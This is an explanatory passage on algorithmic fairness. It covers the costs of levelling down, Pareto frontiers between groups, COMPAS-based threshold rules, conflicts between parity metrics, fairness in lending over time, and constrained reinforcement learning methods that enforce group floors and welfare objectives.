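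A more practical reply is that levelling down can force a change that helps people later. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents welcomed this as a step towards equal rights. But levelling down can also be used to resist equal rights. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closure stand. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could deliberately degrade a model to stop a company from releasing it before it worked acceptably for everyone. In such cases the loss is temporary or serves a goal that people can debate. Equalising error rates during training serves no such goal, and patients whose cancers the model misses as a result would probably never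 learn why.

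## What is proved about the cost of protecting subgroups

In the two-town example, places were scarce, so B could gain only if A lost. Many decisions have no such limit. For example, diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, proved what the frontier between two groups looks like in such cases.

### The frontier between two groups

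In their model, an algorithm uses the available facts about a person to make a yes-or-no decision. A group's error is the average loss its members suffer from wrong decisions, $e_R$ for the Red group and $e_B$ for the Blue. One algorithm is more accurate than another if both errors are lower, and fairer if the gap $|e_R - e_B|$ is smaller. The frontier is the set of error pairs for which no other algorithm can lower one of these three quantities without raising another. It includes the best outcomes for a designer who minimises total error, one who follows the max-min rule and one who puts equality above all.

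The shape of the trade-off depends on whether the inputs favour one group. Suppose half the patients in each group are ill, and a test is right for all Red patients but only 60% of Blue patients.

| Rule | Red errors | Blue errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| Follow it half the time, otherwise toss a coin | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
| Always toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

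Following the test is best for both groups, and any move from there towards equal error rates means more wrong diagnoses for both. Liang, Lu and colleagues call such inputs group-skewed, because Red has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for Blue. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best algorithm. The main theorem is that the frontier is the ordinary Pareto frontier when inputs are group-balanced. It can include a stretch where both groups lose accuracy to narrow the gap between their error rates only if the inputs are group-skewed.

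The reason is geometric. A designer can choose between two algorithms at random, so the attainable pairs of errors form a convex region, one without holes or dents. With group-balanced inputs, the point with the lowest error for Red lies on one side of the line where the errors are equal and the point with the lowest error for Blue lies on the other, so the lower edge of the region crosses that line between them. At the crossing the gap is zero, and neither group's error can fall without the other's rising, so even a strict egalitarian has no reason to make both groups worse off.

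*Algorithm Design* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, calls reducing accuracy for both groups "justified" if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. "Justified" here means only that someone with consistent preferences could choose it. Some people have such preferences. In one experiment that Liang, Lu and colleagues cite, 31% of participants favoured more equal divisions that made somebody worse off without making anyone better off.

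### Hiding group membership

Removing group membership from the inputs can hurt both groups. Suppose a blood test has three possible results. A low result always means health and a high one always means illness. A fifth of each group gets a middling result, which means illness for 90% of these Red patients and 10% of these Blue ones. A doctor who may not consider group membership has to apply one rule to all middling results:

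| Rule for middling results | Red errors | Blue errors |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 2% | 18% |
| Toss a coin | 10% | 10% |
| Don't treat | 18% | 2% |
| Treat only Red patients | 2% | 2% |

The last rule requires knowing each patient's group, and no other rule is better for either group. Liang, Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a regulator who controls the inputs while a hospital or bank chooses the most accurate algorithm. If the permitted inputs are strictly group-balanced, the regulator can use group membership to improve on any result achievable without it, reducing at least one of the two groups' errors or the gap without making any of the three worse. The proof assumes that the inputs are good enough that the hospital or bank would rather use them than ignore them.

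When inputs are group-skewed, a regulator who cares enough about equality can have reason to ban one. A hospital that sees the test with 60% accuracy for Blue patients will use it, so a regulator who wants equal errors above all would withhold it. But once group membership is available, completely banning any other input that would affect decisions makes every such regulator worse off. Liang, Lu and colleagues apply this to university admissions, where the case for excluding test scores is stronger if the law also forbids considering race. Of the two standard health datasets they checked, one was group-skewed and the other was borderline, so a developer has to measure whether its own inputs are group-skewed.

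An algorithm that can use group membership freely can apply the best rule for each group separately, which gives both groups their lowest attainable error. This also minimises total error, satisfies the max-min rule and meets every floor that any algorithm could meet, so imposing those rules does not increase error. Only requiring equal errors does, and the whole increase falls on the better-off group. In the first example, equal errors would mean deliberately misdiagnosing 40% of Red patients. Floors and max-min rules therefore involve a trade-off only when there is a further complication, such as scarce places, a ban on using group membership (US law forbids lenders to base decisions explicitly on race or sex), or a decision-maker whose aims differ from those of the people affected.

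### Separate cut-offs

Aims differ in pretrial detention, where courts weigh public safety against the liberty of people who are awaiting trial. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, describe the court's problem as maximising

$$E\big[d(X)\,(p(X) - c)\big]$$

where $d(X)$ is 1 if the rule detains a person with characteristics $X$ and 0 if it doesn't, $p(X)$ is the chance that this person would commit a violent crime if released, and $c$ is the cost of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least $c$, whatever their group. With a constraint that requires demographic parity or equal false positive rates (the share detained among people who would not have committed a violent crime), the best rule is still a cut-off on risk, but generally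 a different one for each group.

Under demographic parity, the rule has to detain the same share of each group, so it prevents the most crime by using a cut-off that detains the riskiest members of each. For false positive rates, the proof considers a rule that isn't a cut-off, and so detains some people in a group while releasing others at higher risk. Each low-risk person released lowers the expected number of detainees who would not have committed a violent crime by more than each higher-risk person detained raises it. The court can therefore detain more people at the same false positive rate, and the net increase consists entirely of people who would have committed a violent crime, so the original rule was not the best. The theorem assumes that the risk estimates are correct and ignores long-term effects. It also treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally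 harmful, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that these two assumptions can be relaxed.

Fairness in this sense makes the overall outcome worse whenever the two groups' cut-offs differ. The cut-offs usually differ even if both groups have the same average risk, because one group may have more people far above the average.

To estimate the cost, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores. They trained their own risk model without race and compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants. A single cut-off detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people with no arrest for a violent crime in the following two years, it detains 32% and 14%. The constraints reduce these disparities at the following cost:

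| Constraint | Detainees whom the single cut-off would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The last column shows the rise in the crime that remains, whereas the price of fairness is the share of the best attainable total lost to a fairness constraint. A 9% rise in remaining crime could equal more or less than 9% of the crime that detention prevents. The estimates also use arrests as a proxy for crimes. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the model overstates their risk and probably also overstates how much crime parity would add.

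The 2026 paper *Fairness vs Performance* extends the threshold theorem to partial fairness, from no constraint to full equality, and to fairness scores based on max-min, priority to the worse-off or a minimum for each group. It also lets the effect of a decision depend on how things turn out. For example, a treatment might benefit a sick patient by 1 and harm a healthy one by 1, so someone with a chance $p$ of being sick gains $2p - 1$ on average. For all these measures, the best trade-offs between the decision-maker's utility and fairness use a cut-off for each group. The proof shows that if a group's rule is not a cut-off, the decision-maker can adjust decisions at two levels of $p$, in a proportion that keeps the group's average benefit fixed and raises the decision-maker's utility.

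Sometimes, though, the best rule selects the people below the cut-off. In an example with invented data, the decision-maker gains 1 from treating a sick person and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a constraint it treats everyone whose probability $p$ of being sick is above one third. The constraint limits the difference between the groups' average benefits. As the limit tightens, the cut-off for one group rises to 0.42, which spares people whom treatment would harm on average. In the other group, the decision-maker eventually treats everyone, including people who are almost certainly healthy. To narrow the gap further, it stops treating the members of that group who are most likely to be sick. This is a particularly bad case of levelling down, and it arises because the constraint applies to a difference. A max-min rule would give the decision-maker no reason to harm the better-off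 group.

*Fairness vs Performance* also tests an existing training method on US census records. The method had no access to the protected attribute, but when required to reduce the gap in selection rates, it still approximated separate cut-offs for the two groups, apparently because other inputs indicated group membership. This result comes from one dataset, but it suggests that hiding group membership may make group-specific treatment less precise without preventing it.

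The theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions with one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't cover equalised odds, which constrains two rates. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) solves the problem for one pair of constraints. The share of selected people who qualify must be the same in every group, and so must the share of rejected people who qualify. No simple cut-off achieves this. In every group but one, the best rule rejects some people while selecting less promising members of the same group.

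### Why parity metrics conflict

Equalised odds and predictive parity, the measures at issue in the COMPAS dispute, conflict when groups qualify at different rates, and the reason is arithmetic. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who qualify. Let $t$ be the share of qualified people whom the system selects, and $v$ the share of selected people who qualify. The false positive rate, here the share selected among people who don't qualify, is then

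$$f = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t$$

Suppose a share $b$ of a group is qualified, the system selects a share $t$ of those qualified people, and a share $v$ of everyone it selects is qualified. Then a share $bt$ of the group is qualified and selected, and a share $bt(1-v)/v$ is unqualified and selected. Dividing the second share by $1-b$, the share of the group that is unqualified, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same $t$ and $v$ but different base rates $b$, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false positives or selects no qualified people.

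For example, suppose the system selects 60% of those who qualify in both groups, and 75% of the people it selects in each group qualify. The false positive rate is then 20% in a group where half qualify, but 5% in a group where a fifth do. Alexandra Chouldechova examined this conflict for COMPAS in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), and concluded that a tool free of predictive bias can still affect groups unequally, depending on how and where people use it.

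Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues summarise. A score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend in every group. Suppose the designer also wants the average score of people who reoffend to be the same in every group, say $s_1$, and likewise the average score of those who don't, $s_0$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

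$$b\,s_1 + (1-b)\,s_0 = b$$

This rearranges to $s_0 = b\,(1 - s_1 + s_0)$. The equation can hold for two different values of $b$ only if $s_0 = 0$ and $s_1 = 1$, which means perfect prediction.

COMPAS came close to calibration between groups, since 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. But calibration is a weak safeguard by itself. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk score above 30%, where 20% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants would reoffend. If an official gives every white defendant a score of 20% but sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, the scores can be calibrated for both groups, yet the court detains only Black defendants.

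Different base rates create no such conflict for a no-harm constraint. If the old policy is still available and would still produce the same outcomes, keeping it satisfies the constraint for every group. The best policy under the constraint therefore has a total at least as high as the old one's.

Lily Hu and Yiling Chen proved for one common type of classifier that tightening even a single parity constraint can leave both groups worse off. An invented example shows one way this can happen. A lender is not allowed to consider group membership, and it profits only from applicants with a particular credential, which 50% of group A and 30% of the equally large group B hold. Without a constraint, the lender lends to everyone who has the credential. If the groups' lending rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points, it can comply by refusing half of these applicants at random, which leaves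 25% of A and 15% of B with loans. It could also comply by lending to half of the people without the credential, but this costs more if the average loss on such a loan exceeds two thirds of the profit on a good one. In that case the lender refuses applicants instead, and people in both groups who would have benefited from a loan don't get one. A lender that could use group membership would have no reason to refuse more members of B, because that would widen the gap.

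### When decisions change the next round

The results so far concern a single round of decisions, but a loan also affects whether the borrower will get the next one. Lydia Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that parity rules in lending can lower the credit scores of the group they favour. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score, while defaulting lowers it, usually by more.

Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a score and default takes away 150. A loan then raises a person's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Suppose also that the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at 80%. In a group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. If the lender starts with the safest applicants, the results are:

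| Loans to the group | Change in the group's average score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | 10 |
| 40 | +12 | 0 |
| 60 | +4.5 | −30 |
| 80 | −3 | −60 |

Without a fairness constraint, the lender makes 20 loans to this group. If demographic parity requires the lender to match the 80% lending rate of a larger, safer group, this group's average score falls. A 40% rate would have helped this group the most. So whether parity helps depends on how much it increases lending.

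Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, build on this model. They sort people by what a loan would be expected to do for the lender and for the borrower's score:

| Category | Lender | Borrower's score | Chance of repayment in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | gains | rises | 80% or more |
| Investment candidates | loses | rises | two thirds to 80% |
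| Unprofitable and degrading | loses | falls | below two thirds |
| Extractive candidates | gains | falls | nobody |

The last category is empty because Jabbari and Wang assume, following Liu and colleagues, that a loan is profitable only if the borrower is likely enough to repay that their score would hold steady or rise. This assumption fails for a lender that profits from borrowers whose finances are getting worse.

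### The price in one round

Jabbari and Wang's fairness constraint limits the gap between the groups' average scores after the loans to at most $\alpha$. They define the price of fairness by the worst case over all populations $I$ that satisfy their assumptions:

$$\text{PoF} = \max_I \left(1 - \frac{\text{lender's best profit under the constraint}}{\text{lender's best profit without it}}\right)$$

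They prove that in one round this price approaches 1, the loss of all profit, as $\alpha$ approaches zero. In the population they construct, members of A always repay, and each loan raises the borrower's score. Members of B have a lower score, at which the lender only breaks even and a loan barely improves the score. Every loan to A therefore widens the gap between the groups, and loans to B barely narrow it, so the lender can comply only by turning away nearly all of A.

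A strict enough constraint can rule out almost all of the profit even when the groups are nearly alike. Suppose 99% of each group have almost no chance of repaying. The remaining 1% of group A always repay, and the lender breaks even on the remaining 1% of group B, so all the profit comes from that 1% of A. Jabbari and Wang prove this result only for policies that never lend to the unprofitable and degrading category.

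The result also requires the allowed gap to be smaller than the difference between the groups. Without a constraint, the lender treats people with equal scores alike. If the groups differ in only 1% of their members and scores run from 0 to 1, their averages can't differ by more than 0.01, so the lender loses nothing under a constraint that allows a gap of 0.01. Jabbari and Wang also give conditions for a lower price, but these guarantee only that the price stays below a bound that is always at least seven eighths.

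The high price comes from limiting a gap. In their construction, a no-harm constraint would cost nothing, because lending to A leaves B's scores where they were. The cost of the max-min rule also has a limit in a more general setting. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis proved in *The Price of Fairness* (2011) that with $n$ groups it loses at most

$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

of the total, if the designer can mix policies and measures each group's outcome as a share of the best that group could get. This is one ninth for two groups and about two thirds for ten. The worst case for two groups has one policy that gives them 1 and 0.5, and another that gives them 0 and 1. Mixing these two to one gives each group two thirds, a total of 1.33 instead of 1.5. The total here belongs to the groups, while in Jabbari and Wang's model it belongs to the lender, so the two prices aren't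 directly comparable.

Jabbari and Wang calculated the one-round loss from the fairness constraint for the FICO credit scores of white and Black people in the United States, and for invented scores. In both cases the loss fell to zero once the constraint allowed a wide enough gap, which had to be wider for the real scores. They assumed that the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score rather than using data on actual defaults.

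### Investing in low scorers

Over many rounds, a lender can reduce the cost of the fairness constraint by lending to the investment candidates as well as to the profitable applicants. It loses money on the candidates at first, but their scores tend to rise, and most eventually reach the maximum score and become as profitable as anyone else. The early losses are finite, so they shrink as a share of total profit over time. A patient lender would make the same investments without the constraint, which is largely why the constraint costs so little in the long run. The lender must still be able to absorb the early losses and, in practice, keep its borrowers long enough to earn the money back.

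Luck complicates the proof, because a few early defaults could push an investment candidate into the category that the lender avoids. Jabbari and Wang's first theorem deals with this by assuming that defaults are very rare. For everyone to whom the lender might lend, the chance of default must be at most

$$\frac{\beta}{N \cdot x_{\max}}$$

where $\beta$ measures A's initial lead among these people, $x_{\max}$ is the highest possible score and $N$ is a large constant. With a lead of 20 points, a maximum of 100 and $N = 10$, that is 2%. Lending to someone with a 2% risk of default loses money only if a default costs at least 49 times what a repaid loan earns. So the low scorers in this theorem are people who almost always repay, which is a long way from most applicants with poor credit.

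The theorem further assumes that each success cuts the chance of failure to a third or less, and that people with the maximum score never fail. The lender keeps lending only to people who have succeeded every time. Under these conditions, the gap between the groups shrinks by at least $\beta/2$ with 99% probability, and the price falls to roughly the chance of default. The proof covers this low price only when the allowed gap is at least $\beta$ plus an allowance for people in the unprofitable and degrading category. Those people never get a loan, so their part of the gap remains.

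A second theorem drops the assumption that defaults are rare. The lender makes several loans to each person before updating the score, so that good and bad luck average out, and the loss from protecting subgroups falls to zero over time. This requires the expected change in the score to be a positive whole number, and the number of loans needed per round grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Neither theorem includes a budget, whereas a training programme with 50 places could not simply add the investment candidates to the people it already serves.

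Jabbari and Wang tested the idea by simulating a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a lender that maximised immediate profit, and more than two lenders that enforced fairness in every round. Repayment in the simulation didn't follow the pattern that the first theorem assumes, which suggests that the result holds more widely than the proof shows. But the published settings also appear to violate the assumption that rules out extractive candidates. A success earns the lender 2 and raises the borrower's score by 2, while a failure loses the lender 2 and lowers the score by 14. A person with a 70% chance of success, about the average in the disadvantaged group, would earn the lender 0.8 per round and lose 2.8 points. If these are the values they used, the lender that maximised immediate profit was lowering its own customers' scores, and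 part of the investment policy's advantage came from not doing so.

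## Algorithms that train under subgroup constraints

Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so a developer who has chosen a group floor still has to work it into that number. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, show how to do this for a very large number of overlapping groups. In their model, a system passes through a series of states over $H$ steps. A state could be a neighbourhood that needs disaster relief, and an action could be a delivery. Each state belongs to one or more groups, which receive whatever reward the system earns there. If $g(s)$ is 1 when state $s$ belongs to group $g$ and 0 when it doesn't, the group's expected reward under a policy $\pi$ is

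$$V^g(\pi) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\, g(s_t)\right]$$

The total expected reward $V^{tot}(\pi)$ is the same sum without $g(s_t)$. With $\alpha$ now standing for the floor, the problem is

$$\max_\pi V^{tot}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^g(\pi) \geq \alpha \ \text{ for every group } g$$

$V^g$ is a group's total, not its average, so a common $\alpha$ sets the same minimum total for a group of 50 people as for a group of 5,000. To set a floor on average outcomes, the developer has to set each group's $\alpha$ to that floor multiplied by the group's size. The method allows a different $\alpha$ for each group.

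### Turning a floor into a reward

The usual technique attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint. This is an adjustable penalty $\lambda_g \geq 0$ for every unit by which group $g$ falls short:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V^{tot}(\pi) + \sum_g \lambda_g \left(V^g(\pi) - \alpha\right)$$

Both $V^{tot}$ and $V^g$ add up rewards step by step, so the developer can collect the terms for each step into one altered reward:

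$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a)\left(1 + \sum_g \lambda_g\, g(s)\right) - \frac{\alpha}{H}\sum_g \lambda_g$$

The last term is the same whatever the system does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The other terms amount to the original reward with group weights. For example, if a state belongs to two groups with multipliers of 0.5 and 0.2, its reward is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this weighted reward.

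In the two-town example, suppose the agency sets a floor of 15% for group B, or 7.5 jobs. A job for B then has weight $1 + \lambda$. As with fixed group weights, the best policy changes when this weight passes two, so B gets none of the 50 places in town 1 if $\lambda$ is below 1 and all of them if it is above 1.

### The learner and the regulator

Nobody knows the right multipliers in advance, and setting them by hand can shift the problem from one subgroup to another. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical delivery company whose system neglects some areas. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, the system starts neglecting other areas.

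Eaton and colleagues find the multipliers through a repeated game between two parts of the training software, a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner trains the policy that maximizes the current altered reward. The regulator then measures how each group fares and puts more weight on the one furthest below its floor. After many rounds, the algorithm outputs a mixture of all the learner's policies, and the user draws one at random.

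A simple version for the two towns raises $\lambda$ by 0.24 for every job by which B misses the floor, and lowers it by 0.24 for every job above the floor:

| Round | $\lambda$ | Members of B in town 1 | Jobs for B | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 50 | 10 | 45 |

From then on, the two policies alternate. B's average approaches 7.5 jobs and the total approaches 47.5, the highest total the agency can achieve with this floor.

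The regulator in Eaton and colleagues' method shifts weight more abruptly, putting the largest permitted weight, $C$, on a single group at a time. Averaging over many rounds produces the finer adjustments. Their proof requires the regulator to do nearly as well, on average, as the best fixed weights would have done in hindsight. The average policy and the average weights then come close to an equilibrium, where neither side could gain much by changing. If $C$ is high enough, no group can have a large shortfall near this equilibrium, because the regulator would gain by putting more weight on that group. If $C$ is too low, the method fails. In the two towns, a limit below 1 would leave B with no places in town 1, however long training went on.

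### Groups that cross several attributes

Floors for men, women, younger people and older people don't protect older men. Suppose these four combinations are equally large and have the following employment rates:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Older | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every row and column meets a 50% floor, but older men and younger women are both at 40%. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes, a designer can define $2^d$ groups by requiring some of the attributes and ignoring the others. Twenty attributes give more than a million groups, too many to measure one by one in every round.

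Eaton and colleagues avoid listing the groups. Their regulator searches for the worst-served group, as a route planner finds a short route without trying every route. To stop the regulator's choices from swinging too sharply between groups, the algorithm adds a few made-up profiles with random rewards to the record. For groups such as "disabled women over 50", $d$ profiles are enough, each with every attribute except one. A profile belongs to a group unless the group's definition requires the missing attribute, so no two groups contain the same set of profiles. The number of rounds the proof requires then grows roughly with $d^{2.5}$ instead of $2^d$. The proof assumes that the software can quickly find the worst-served group and retrain the policy, but either step can be slow in practice.

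Their experiment used a simpler algorithm, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. This algorithm always converges, but in the worst case it can take exponentially long. An agent moved around a small network whose nodes were divided into three groups by number of connections. Each step in a node earned 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with higher rewards for better-connected groups. Without a constraint, the best policy was to go to a node in the best-connected group and stay there. With a floor of 0.04 per step for each group, all three groups reached the floor within a few rounds and stayed above it.

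Meeting the floor lowers the agent's total by about one third, from 0.30 per step to about 0.20, because the agent has to spend 40% of its time in the poorest group and 20% in the middle one, which leaves only 40% for the richest. The groups did not overlap, so the experiment tested the game but not the method for handling crossed attributes.

### Policies that meet a floor only on average

In the two-town mixture, one policy gives B 5 jobs and the other gives it 10, so B gets 7.5 only on average. If the agency draws a new policy for each group of arrivals, B's average approaches 7.5 over time. If it draws one policy and uses it for ten years, B has an even chance of spending the decade below its floor.

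Eaton and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose replacing $h$, the amount by which a group falls short, with $\max(0, h)$, so that a group gets no credit for exceeding the floor. But in their appendix, they apply this formula to the mixture's average shortfall. In the two towns that average is already zero, so the mixture still passes, and they note that the change leaves the set of acceptable mixtures the same. To exclude this mixture, they would have to set negative shortfalls to zero before averaging, which gives $(2.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25$. That penalty depends on each policy's expected total and no longer adds up step by step, so ordinary reinforcement learning can't train on it directly.

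They also suggest testing the policies in the mixture and keeping one that works. In the two towns, this would mean giving B all 50 places, which would result in 2.5 fewer jobs than an even split.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, produce a single usable policy by adding a small bonus for randomness to the learner's reward. The best response then changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of jumping from one extreme to the other, so the policy and the multiplier can both settle. The resulting policy is still random, but it randomises individual decisions. In the two-town example, it could pair each member of A with a member of B and toss a coin to decide which of them goes to town 1. B would get about 25 places and rarely fewer than 18.

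Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes as close as desired to the best total and to meeting every floor. Halving the permitted error takes roughly 11 times as many training updates, compared with roughly a thousand times as many under the guarantee for an earlier method with similarly weak assumptions. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of guarantee to systems that learn while exploring, and find much smaller oscillations in a synthetic test.

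These proofs don't cover the large neural networks that developers use in practice. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025), which trains teams of agents with a fairness multiplier, notes that when a neural network represents the policy, the conditions its solution satisfies don't guarantee the best overall policy. Developers therefore have to measure whether such a system meets its floors.

### When the best action depends on the past

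Welfare functions are harder to train on than floors. A floor sets a minimum for a group's expected reward, which is a sum over steps. Most welfare functions apply a nonlinear function to each group's total or rank the totals, so the value of the next reward depends on what each group has already received.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two groups. Their welfare function sorts the groups' totals and gives the lower one more weight. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, and the system can give one more unit to either group:

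| Received so far | Score if group 1 gets the unit | Score if group 2 gets the unit |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 2 × 2 + 11 = 15 | 2 × 3 + 10 = 16 |
| (2, 10) | 2 × 3 + 10 = 16 | 2 × 2 + 11 = 15 |

The situation is otherwise identical, but the right choice reverses. A policy that sees only the current state can't tell the two cases apart.

The remedy is to add past rewards to the state. The system then sees the pair $(s, R)$, where $R$ lists what each group has received so far. Each action earns the amount by which it raises the welfare function $\phi$:

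$$\tilde{r} = \phi(R + r) - \phi(R)$$

At (10, 2) the score is 14, so helping group 2 gives a reward of 2 and helping group 1 gives a reward of 1. As with rewards based on forecasts of life satisfaction, these rewards add up to the final score minus the first. Ordinary reinforcement learning works again, but with a much larger set of states. With ten groups whose totals can each be any whole number from 0 to 100, there are about $10^{20}$ possible values of $R$.

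This procedure maximises the average of the welfare scores from separate runs, which can differ a lot from the welfare of the average outcomes. Suppose one policy gives everything to group 1 in half the runs and to group 2 in the other half, so the outcomes are (1, 0) or (0, 1), while another always gives both groups 0.4. The first has better average outcomes, (0.5, 0.5), but its Nash product is zero in every run. Siddique and colleagues say their goal is the welfare of average outcomes, but their theorem is about average welfare, and the two are equal only in special cases, such as when outcomes involve no randomness. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) recommends average welfare when a single run matters most, and the welfare of average outcomes when the policy runs many times and rewards accumulate.

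### Measuring outcomes after training

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) was the first paper to point out that a system with past rewards added to its state needs to know what each group has received even after it has stopped learning. An agency would have to keep recording employment by group for as long as it used such a policy, and each decision could take account only of results that had already come in.

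In their example, the first step gives 4 to one of two groups, chosen at random with equal probability, and 0 to the other. In the second step, the system chooses which group gets 4 and which gets 0, and it is scored by the worse-off group's total. A system with access to the first result can always bring both groups to 4. Without it, the system picks the same group again half the time and leaves the other with nothing, so the worse-off group's total averages 2.

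Predicting the missing rewards doesn't help here, because the best prediction for the first step is (2, 2), which doesn't show which group needs help. If there were also a safe option that always gave (3, 3), only a system that couldn't observe outcomes should take it. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise developers who won't have outcome data after release to train with the predicted rewards from the start.

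### Why the Nash product is hard to maximise

Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best average Nash product in every case, unless P = NP, which would mean that many problems that seem hard have fast solutions. Their proof starts from the problem of allocating indivisible items, such as inherited furniture, among people who value them differently. They turn this into a reinforcement learning task in which each step gives one item to one person, who earns a reward equal to the item's value to them. A policy that came close to the best Nash product would also give a near-optimal allocation, which earlier work had shown is hard to compute. The task is hard even though nothing in it is random.

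By contrast, efficient methods exist for maximising the Nash product of average outcomes, as long as the policy can randomise. The hardness result also concerns the worst case, so an agency with two groups and a few hundred placements could probably still solve the problem. Fan and colleagues offer an algorithm that tracks past rewards and provably converges, though not necessarily to the best policy. In two simulated tasks, it outperformed fixed group weights and mixtures of single-objective policies.

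Siddique and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. They leave the original policy unchanged and train a second network to score each action by its effect on welfare, then combine the two when the system acts. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, with the species as the two groups, this protected the rarer species better than training on welfare from the start. It worked much less well in a simulated farm with four crops:

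| Method | Total reward | Reward from the worst-served crop |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 700 | 0.01 |
| Original policy with welfare scores added | 804 | 0.03 |
| Policy trained on welfare | 483 | 52 |

The combined method raised the total but left the worst-served crop with practically nothing. Training on welfare helped that crop greatly but sharply reduced the total. These figures are for one learning algorithm. With the two others that Siddique and colleagues tried, even training on welfare left the worst-served crop near zero, so a correct objective does not guarantee that training will find a fair policy.

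Some researchers train several policies and let people choose among them after seeing what each would do, instead of fixing the rule before training. Kim and colleagues compute a small set of policies that covers every rule from max-min to the plain average, including the Nash product. In a public health example, three policies were enough to reach at least 60% of the best possible score under any of these rules. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) train policies with different trade-offs between performance and several parity metrics. In simulated hiring and fraud detection, they found fairer policies that performed only slightly worse.

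### Constraints that hold with high confidence

The regulator can run a policy hundreds of times in a simulation to see how each group fares, but a developer working with real people often has only records from an earlier policy. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) adapts the multiplier method to such records. The adapted method predicts the result of each decision, then corrects the predictions using cases where the outcome is known. Its constraint penalises differences between groups in either direction, so unlike a floor, it could lead to levelling down.

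Estimates from records can be wrong, and a policy that appears to meet a floor may not. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, therefore put a limit on the chance of this mistake. They require an algorithm $a$, given data $D$, to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \leq 0\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

Here $g$ measures harm and is positive when the harm is unacceptable, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, such as 5%. A no-harm requirement would use a separate constraint for each group, with $g$ equal to the group's baseline outcome minus its outcome under the new policy.

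The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a policy that seems likely to produce good results and meet the constraints. It uses the other part to test, with standard statistics, whether the policy meets every constraint with high enough confidence. If the policy passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place. The algorithm keeps the test data separate because a policy chosen for its good results on one set of records will usually look better on those records than it really is.

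Thomas and colleagues tested their method on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Their method kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence. When the task was to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, two existing fairness methods each violated at least one of five parity constraints on new data.

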